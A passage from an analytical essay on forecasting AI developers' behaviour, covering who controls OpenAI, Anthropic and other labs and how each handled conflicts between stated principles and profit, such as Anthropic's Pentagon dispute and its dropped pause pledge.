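Those are good reasons to keep the assumption, but not to use it alone. The best performers in later forecasting tournaments were also "foxes rather than hedgehogs", according to slides by Parus Analytics, and arithmetic explains part of their advantage. Suppose that in 1993 an argument from military security implied a 90% chance that Ukraine would keep its weapons, and an argument from its poverty and need for Western help implied 40%. Ukraine gave them up, so the squared errors of the two forecasts are 0.81 and 0.16, an average of 0.485, while a combined forecast of 65% has a squared error of 0.42. Had Ukraine kept them, the average would have been 0.185 and the combined forecast's error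 0.12. A forecaster who can't tell in advance which argument is better does best to combine them.

### A starting estimate with stated odds

The maximiser model is most useful as a first estimate to adjust with other evidence. Suppose the ferry company is about to lose the subsidy for its island route, and that 80% of similar companies dropped the route within a year of losing theirs, odds of 4 to 1 in favour of dropping it. This company has publicly promised to keep sailing. If such promises were twice as common among companies that kept their routes as among those that dropped them, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the company is also short of cash, and that was three times as common among companies that dropped their routes, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. Multiplying the odds assumes that the two clues are unrelated, so a forecaster should adjust less if companies tend to make promises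 when they are short of cash.

Besides fixing the prediction and its deadline in advance, the forecaster should state a probability. Mearsheimer's statement that Hungary and Romania "may" go to war was compatible with any outcome, whereas a forecast of a 20% chance of war by 2000 could have been scored. Scores also show whether the adjustments are worth making. If 80% of companies in these cases drop their routes, saying 80% every time gives an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster whose adjusted estimates score worse than that over fifty or so cases should go back to saying 80%.

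## AI developers: owners, founders and investors

To make a first estimate of what an AI developer will do, a forecaster needs to know who can overrule its managers and what those people want. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say their mission is to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Many sceptics ignore these missions because they think no developer can put anything ahead of profit for long.

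### The argument from capital

The sceptics' argument has four steps:

- Building the best models costs more than a charity or a rich founder can pay.
- Only investors and large technology companies have enough money and computing capacity.
- They supply it only to developers that they expect to maximise profit.
- They can withdraw it from a developer that puts something else first.

If all this is true, the leading developers will be maximisers whatever their founders intended. This is the selection argument again, except that investors, rather than customers, choose which companies survive.

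The costs are enormous. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, puts the company's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure, which is probably a narrower count. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of the larger figure. Customers or new investors have to provide the rest, so even founders who answered to nobody would need to sell a great deal of AI.

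There are also few suppliers. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $33 billion, part of which depends on reaching milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, warned that the share price would continue to reflect a risk premium unless Anthropic set out a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. Suppliers like Amazon have leverage even without votes, although they would lose income by cutting off a large customer.

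The third step is the weakest. Suppose investors think a developer would be worth $2 trillion if it maximised profit, but $1.6 trillion under founders who will sometimes put safety first. They will still invest but pay less for the shares, as in Jensen and Meckling's account of agency costs. Anyone who buys at a valuation of $1.5 trillion expects a gain. Only a developer with unusually good prospects can raise money this way, like the cash-hoarding firms in Dutta and Radner's model.

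Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was close to a test of this. The company warned buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on. It still sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70–78, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The previous record belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. Its sale in June raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in the end (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*).

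Investors therefore paid a record sum without getting control. The sale shows that a developer can raise money without giving investors power over it, but not that investors will pay for a mission, since they may have expected the founders to pursue profit anyway. The market value later fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to nearer $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

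Many technology companies are controlled by their founders, and investors in those companies have not done badly. Technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter and reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, because the founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on keeping control.

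### OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Evidence for the last step, that suppliers can punish a developer, comes mainly from OpenAI. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and Microsoft, the subsidiary's largest investor, had no seat on that board.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2026). Four days after the dismissal, Altman was returning and most of the directors behind it were leaving, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*.

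The evidence is mixed on whether this was a victory of profit over safety, as people often claim. Fortune reported that safety was part of the reason for the dismissal, whereas an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the board had also given them almost no explanation, and many of them liked Altman.

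The crisis is better evidence about power. Whatever its legal rights, a board can lose control of a company if the staff are united and another company has the computing capacity to employ them all. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, but the offer would have had little effect if half the staff had wanted to stay.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit part into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Unlike the hospitals that converted, OpenAI kept a charity in charge, at least formally. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors. The foundation received 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. Investors' returns are no longer capped. Under the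 old structure, profits above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the non-profit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware won several concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, explains the concessions. The company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but they may weigh the mission against profit on everything else, including lobbying. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own safety tests.

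Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any year. If each share has one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes in October 2025 would have required Microsoft's 27% and about 84% of the shares held by employees and other investors. That majority would be hard to assemble, but Microsoft has other ways to put pressure on OpenAI, which had promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

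The Foundation's independence is more doubtful than its powers. Almost all of its directors also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not, and neither does Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Day to day, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to block a release.

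The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and that it gave away about $41 million that year. The restructuring was only two months old, so the small sum is weak evidence about its generosity. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives even a charitable director a reason to prefer speed to caution. OpenAI may also acquire many more shareholders. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 but had not decided when to hold it.

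### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between its seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the other three directors. The shares of business partners such as Amazon and Google generally have no votes.

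The trust therefore appears to control the board, but its majority depends on one of its four seats. A committee of the board can refuse the trust's nominee for that seat, or refuse to let the trust remove that director without alleging misconduct, and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the employees side with the founders, the founders' three directors and the disputed fourth could outvote the trust's other three. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

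Shortly before the share sale, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would usually have broken a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), written under the pseudonym loops.

Even a full board might not follow the trust's wishes, because the trust chooses directors but does not tell them how to vote. Its four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, a former head of the US central bank, a national security specialist and a physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any rule requiring managers to ask the board before releasing a dangerous model.

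If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, so outside investors decide. The special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, nobody can take control by buying shares on the market, which blocks the takeovers that Hart and Zingales thought would turn clean companies into dirty ones.

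The structure also means that the founders bear only a small share of the loss when they give up profit. Each owns about 240 million shares, or 1.3% of the company. A decision that lowered its value by $100 billion would cost each of them about $1.3 billion, or only about $270 million if they had already given away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged to do. This makes it easier for a founder to sacrifice profit, whether out of sincere commitment to the mission or out of vanity.

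### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

When Google bought the London research company DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used the technology. It never published the board's members or decisions. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. Google DeepMind is now a division of Alphabet, a very profitable company whose two founders hold just over half the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders can argue with Alphabet's managers or resign, but they cannot overrule them.

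Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook. Between 2020 and 2024 the company lost more than $60 billion on the division that makes virtual-reality headsets. Most chief executives would have lost their jobs over that. Musk has a similar hold over xAI through SpaceX, so neither founder has to fear a shareholder revolt. Both companies still need capital, however. In October 2026 Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI, KSL reported.

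The argument from capital applies least to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early models with the profits of a hedge fund, and said in 2024 that its difficulty was getting advanced chips, not money. Liang is less constrained by investors than Altman or the Amodeis but more constrained by governments, since the Chinese government can restrict what DeepSeek releases and the American government can restrict which chips it buys.

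### What founders and researchers appear to want

If founders make the final decisions, a forecaster has to judge what they want. Public statements are of little help. OpenAI gave up nothing, for example, when Altman argued in June 2026 that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026).

Private messages are better evidence, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some public. In 2017 OpenAI's founders, including Musk, were discussing how to turn it into a company. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, warned Musk that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over human-level AI, and asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Another founder, Greg Brockman, asked in private notes what would make him a billionaire. Each side in the lawsuit chose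 messages that helped its case, so the messages are not a fair sample. Still, the founders argued about control at least as fiercely as about money, which fits Wasserman's finding that founders are often reluctant to give up control.

Their later choices support the same conclusion. Altman reportedly took no shares in the restructured OpenAI, though 2024 reports had said he planned to take billions of dollars' worth. Anthropic's founders would each have about $4 billion left at the offer price after honouring their pledge, and Lichtenberg calculated that they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. If they carry it out, the pledge is good evidence that they don't want as much money as possible, but it isn't evidence that they don't want power, because they give up none.

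Founders may want control to protect the mission. Former OpenAI employees told Nolan that they left mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned a personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Someone who trusts nobody else with a technology will behave very much like someone who simply wants to own it.

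Researchers matter because they are as hard to replace as capital. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, guesses that fewer than 100 people can lead the most important research and that many of them won't simply join whoever pays most. If so, the argument from capital leaves out researchers who can demand something other than profit. A developer with a mission they believe in could hire them for less, so the mission would also be good for business.

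In 2025 Meta made AI researchers some of the largest pay offers in history. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million, the *New York Times* reported. Andrew Tulloch, a founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, refused an offer that the *Wall Street Journal* put at up to $1.5 billion, a description Meta disputed. He joined Meta a few months later. Both refusals are compatible with caring about money. A founder who stays at a start-up and owns 3% of it would have a stake worth $1.5 billion if the company reached a value of $50 billion.

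Daniel Kokotajlo's decision is more informative. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists found out about it, so he kept the shares, but he couldn't have known this would happen when he refused.

Such people exist, but they may not stay. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and joined a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Each such resignation leaves a staff slightly more comfortable with what the company is doing. Anthropic has also grown from a small group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 people, and former employees told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its original culture.

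### Whether a developer has to race

Developers often say that they must build dangerous systems quickly because others will do it if they don't. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic made a version of this argument in its filing. The company expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI, and would accept most limits on its pace only if the whole industry accepted them too.

A simple model shows the argument's assumptions. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. Each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. The chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 10% if the winner was careful and 30% if it was fast. The table gives one developer's average payoff, depending on how much it values a safe win by its rival.

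| Value of a rival's safe win | Both careful | It is fast, rival careful | It is careful, rival fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 56 | 18 | 35 |
| 60 | 72 | 67 | 52 | 56 |
| 100 | 90 | 74 | 74 | 70 |

A developer that values only its own win does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Two such developers therefore both go fast and get 35 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had been careful. If each values the other's win at 60, going fast is best only when the rival is fast too, so an agreement that both could check would be enough to stop the race. A developer that doesn't mind who wins should be careful whether or not its rival is.

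A profit-seeker would put the value of a rival's win at or near 0. An idealist who thought the rival would misuse the technology would do the same, and would race just as hard. Observers therefore cannot infer from a developer's speed that it is greedy, or from its good intentions that it will slow down.

The model also assumes that there is one prize and that the loser gets nothing, but Anthropic's results in the third quarter of 2026 suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz thought its models had fallen behind in practical quality, yet its revenue grew by 45% in those three months. If a developer can fall behind and still grow that fast, it could be more cautious than the racing argument implies. That would change if self-improving AI gave the leader an advantage that nobody could overcome, as some developers expect.

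Finally, the model leaves out how one developer's choice affects another's. A developer that releases quickly can prompt rivals to hurry, and so help cause the race it uses as an excuse. Anthropic hopes for the opposite, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In Ziegler and colleagues' market experiments, people gave in most when a single competitor could easily replace everything they held back. Only a few companies can build the best models, so one that slowed down might delay the whole field, and so have more effect than a trader could in those markets.

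### What each structure leads one to expect

| Developer | Who probably has the last word | First assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's managers and founders | Profit |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, unless the Foundation intervenes | Growth and profit, except where the safety committee acts |
| Anthropic | The founders while they agree, and later the trust | The founders' idea of the mission, as far as revenue allows |
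| Meta | Zuckerberg | The founder's wishes, with advertising profits to pay for them |
| xAI | Musk | The founder's wishes, including power over rivals |
| DeepSeek | Liang, within limits set by the state | The founder's wishes, then China's national power |

Profit is a sensible first assumption for almost all AI developers when they make routine decisions, such as what to charge for a subscription, because every founder with an expensive project needs money. Different assumptions about motive give different forecasts when a decision is large and the company can afford to lose money on it. Alphabet would probably close an AI project with no prospect of profit, while Zuckerberg or Musk might fund one for years. Anthropic would probably refuse a takeover at almost any price, which a company with ordinary shares could not easily do.

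Nottingham calls OpenAI and Anthropic "at most mission-constrained profit-maximizers". That is a reasonable description of OpenAI, where a committee can veto certain decisions and managers are otherwise free to pursue growth. At Anthropic, the founders matter more to a forecast, particularly whether they still agree. If the seven split lastingly, public shareholders would gain the deciding vote, and the profit motive would then predict the results of company votes much better.

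## AI developers: decisions in which principle and interest conflicted

A founder can believe in a mission without being willing to sacrifice much for it. The best evidence of what an AI developer will give up for its stated principles comes from decisions in which they conflicted with its profit or power. Leading developers have faced several such decisions since 2023, and observers have drawn very different conclusions from them.

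### The cynical model and the replies to it

Early in 2026 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, put the cynical view in its strongest form, arguing that a leading AI developer is in effect a power maximiser with some shallow safety habits. On this view, the developer will fund safety research, publish safety policies and call for regulation as long as doing so requires little sacrifice. If any of these seriously threatens its power or its progress towards better models, the developer will weaken or abandon it every time.

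In Ruthenis's account, an AI developer acts as if it were maximising power, even though hardly anyone inside it wants power for its own sake. Most of the staff, and perhaps the leaders, sincerely believe in the mission. When principle and interest conflict, they find reasons why the option that brings more power is also the responsible one, and the few who can't are pushed out or resign.

A model that allows for cheap good deeds can explain away an expensive one by calling it cheap afterwards. Ruthenis avoided this by saying in advance what would count against the model. At the time, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift its last restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Ruthenis put most of the probability on four outcomes:

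- Anthropic gives in at once.
- The government uses emergency powers to compel Anthropic, which complies.
- Anthropic seems to win, but gradually drops its safeguards under quiet pressure.
- Anthropic refuses, and the government destroys it.

The last of these fits the model because Ruthenis's claim is about developers that stay at the frontier. If principled developers don't survive, the survivors will look like maximisers, as in the selection argument. Ruthenis's opinion of Anthropic would have improved if the partnership had continued on the same terms and the Pentagon had not worn the company down later, or if the partnership had ended at great cost to Anthropic but it had survived as a leading developer.

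On a milder description, the developer is a constrained maximiser that pursues profit, power or good publicity only in ways its stated principles allow. People who describe companies this way usually add that the description often fits, but not always.

The cynical and constrained models of an AI developer make different predictions only when a precise principle rules out something very valuable. The cynical model then predicts that the developer will break the principle, while the constrained model predicts that it will give up the gain.

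Some readers replied to Ruthenis that power is not a single scale. Suppose a developer can either accept a government's terms and gain contracts and official goodwill, or refuse them, keep control of its product and please its staff. If neither option clearly brings more power, assuming that the developer maximises power does not predict its choice, which may depend instead on how it sees itself. Kitchen's objection to adding up national power applies to companies too.

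Another reply accepts most of the model but is less pessimistic. People who build new AI models mind delays far more than they mind sharing computers, so a safety team might get 5% of a developer's computing capacity without much of a fight. At a company that spends $20 billion a year on computing, that share is worth $1 billion. If the team uses it well, the world benefits even though the company gave up little. However, a safety team that never delays a release may mostly improve the company's image. Either way, this reply is about how much good the easy concessions do, so someone can accept it and still expect developers to refuse the harder ones.

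### OpenAI's promise of computing capacity

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then, for use over four years. The researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

The promise required OpenAI to hand over the computing capacity even when other teams wanted it. A profit maximiser would have broken the promise once it could earn more by using the capacity for products than it would lose through damage to its reputation. A power maximiser would have used the capacity to train better models.

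Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing capacity and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Keeping the promise would have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's computing capacity than the headline figure of 20% suggests. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and five times as much by 2027, the promised 20 units would be 4% of the later total. OpenAI apparently refused to provide even that much, which is a clear success for the cynical model.

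The model is less good at explaining why OpenAI made such a large promise. Breaking it brought bad publicity, and Leike went to work for Anthropic, so a shrewd maximiser would have promised less or kept its promise. Internal politics may be a better explanation. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and a team whose leader has just lost a power struggle would probably have trouble getting resources at any organisation.

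### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. The company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, which researches AI governance.

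Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

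Keeping the pledge might have been extremely expensive. At the 45% quarterly growth Anthropic reached later in 2026, three months without growth would leave its revenue 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. A pause in training would hurt sales more slowly, since customers could still buy the existing models, but investors would react immediately. Assuming that Anthropic maximised either profit or power, one would therefore have predicted that it would drop the pledge before it ever applied.

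Anthropic acknowledged in its new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, so the company had not had to choose between a pause and its revenue. It had already kept a cheaper part of the earlier policy. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, mainly against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, although it was unsure whether its models were dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic (2026) judged that it had done this "at reasonable costs", but that this might not remain true at higher levels.

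Anthropic pointed out in its defence that it could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. Instead, it announced the change and accepted the bad publicity. It also argued that some safeguards may be impossible for one company to build, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". This argument is weaker, because a company that cannot build a safeguard can still pause, and the pledge existed for that case.

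Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to follow its recommendations for the industry when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. In the earlier model of a race, this is the best policy for a developer that values a rival's safe win fairly highly. But a developer that cared only about itself could make the same promise, expecting never to have to act on it.

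Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. By late May it had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions. If a company can rewrite its principles whenever they are about to cost money, the constrained model makes the same predictions as the cynical one. A forecaster using the constrained model therefore has to judge which principles the company would find hard to rewrite.

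### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept a different principle two days after dropping its pledge. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

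Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later court opinion that gives these dates.

The principle plainly required Anthropic to refuse. Giving in seemed more profitable, because the company's public-sector sales were growing quickly and the government was threatening to punish it. A company seeking power had reasons for either choice. Giving in would have kept Claude inside the American military, but it would also have shown that the government could dictate how the company's models behave. For that reason, some cynics read the refusal as a bid for power.

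President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). Hegseth said at first that military contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but by Anthropic's account in Fortune (2026), the formal designation covered only their defence work.

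Anthropic's executives described the likely costs when they sued in March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their estimates:

| What was at risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million, lost immediately |
| Expected yearly revenue from the public sector in 2026 | More than $500 million, which could shrink or disappear |
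| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million, disrupted |
| Total revenue in 2026 | Down by "multiple billions of dollars" |

The executives had reason to make these figures as large as possible, since they were asking a court to stop the harm. In April an appeals court saw less danger, describing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). But even the smallest figure in the table is large compared with what most companies give up for a principle.

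The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that it had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. MeriTalk reported that Lin found a real fear of sabotage hard to reconcile with Hegseth's earlier proposal to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to supply its technology. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for regulation.

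One of the majority's findings against Anthropic was that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. This is good evidence that Anthropic's principle was sincere, because the company had applied limits that lost it goodwill with an important customer before the dispute became public and before it could gain any credit for them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome, and by June it was already about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude with rivals such as OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini, MeriTalk reported.

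Investors seem not to have minded the dispute much. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Its November share sale eventually brought in about $93.5 billion, including shares sold by existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. The company still warned buyers that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

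Anthropic might have been worth even more if it had agreed, so the successful share sale does not show that refusing was profitable. It also does not show that the company's managers expected in February to lose little by refusing. Suppose they saw a 20% chance that the government would destroy half the company's value and an 80% chance that it would destroy 1%. The expected loss would be 10.8%. If they expected the refusal to attract customers and staff worth 3% of the company's value, a profit maximiser would have given in, even though refusing had an 80% chance of a net gain.

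None of the four outcomes Ruthenis thought most likely has happened. What happened is close to the outcome Ruthenis said would count in Anthropic's favour, since the partnership ended and the company is still a leading developer. Whether it ended "at great cost" is debatable. Anthropic's executives expected to lose billions, but the company's value rose enormously anyway. The loss they expected matters more than the later rise, because they had to decide before they knew the result.

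This case should make a cynic somewhat less confident. Suppose someone gave the cynical model a 70% chance of being right and the constrained model 30%, and that the chance of Anthropic refusing and staying at the frontier was 15% under the cynical model and 50% under the constrained one. The probability that the cynical model is right would then fall from 70% to about 41%. So a single case shouldn't settle the question for someone who started out fairly confident, especially as talks about using Anthropic's newer models could still lead to the quiet erosion that Ruthenis predicted.

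### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published a list of things it would not build, including weapons. This pledge lasted longer than OpenAI's promise. Later that year Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won.

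In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. Five months later the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had received one the month before.

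In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven and pledged not to build AI for weapons. In 2025 it dropped the pledge. Profit-seeking predicts both decisions reasonably well if staff unrest threatened profits more in 2018 than in 2025. In 2018 Google was competing fiercely for AI researchers, and Maven was a small contract. By 2025 military demand for AI had grown, and Google had shown that it would tolerate more unrest when it dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

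Hassabis and others may have sincerely changed their minds, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine led many people to think better of defence work. Ruthenis's model allows for that too, because it assumes people's views shift in whatever direction suits the company. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case in which a developer's leaders changed their minds about a principle and it cost them money.

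### Holding back the strongest models

A developer that thinks a model is dangerous can refuse to sell it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations so that they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic's principles required some limit on access to the model. A simple profit maximiser would have sold it to everyone, but restricting access gave up less profit than it seems. The selected organisations included some of the richest customers, and a serious cyberattack that used Claude would have badly damaged Anthropic's business. And if a developer's computers are already in full use, selling a new model to everyone mostly displaces sales of older ones.

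If developers seek power, they are even more likely to hold back their best models, because a developer that keeps a model to itself can use it to write code and do research while its rivals go without it. The public cannot tell from outside whether a developer is holding a model back to protect people or to stay ahead. If the developer also stopped its own staff from using the model, that would be stronger evidence that it was trying to protect people.

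In June the Commerce Department imposed a second limit by restricting exports of two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models. Disabling them was costly, but it isn't a test of principle, because almost any company would obey a legal order.

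### Lobbying on AI bills

If AI developers mean it when they say competition prevents them from slowing down alone, they should support laws that would slow them all down. A profit maximiser would support laws that cost its rivals more than they cost it, and quietly resist the rest.

OpenAI seems to have supported regulation in general but resisted specific laws that would have applied to it. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license powerful AI models. The following month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to write safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

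Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked for changes that made SB 1047 less strict, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder Californian law, SB 53, which makes developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic already did this, so the law required little new of it and obliged its rivals to do the same. Supporting a law that turned its own pledge to pause into a legal duty would have gone much further against its interests, and so would have been far better evidence that it acts on principle.

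In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under discussion. It would have required the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

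The draft fell short of what Anthropic says the world needs. Its own safety policy recommends that outside bodies decide whether each developer's case for the safety of its models is good enough. The cynical model would predict this gap, but a sincere lobbyist might also ask for less than they want in order to get a bill through Congress. One way to tell which explanation is right would be to see whether Anthropic opposed a stronger bill that had a real chance of passing.

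Anthropic's lobbying has carried risks for the company, which warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A developer that only wanted to please the government in power would have said much less about the dangers of AI.

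### Giving models away

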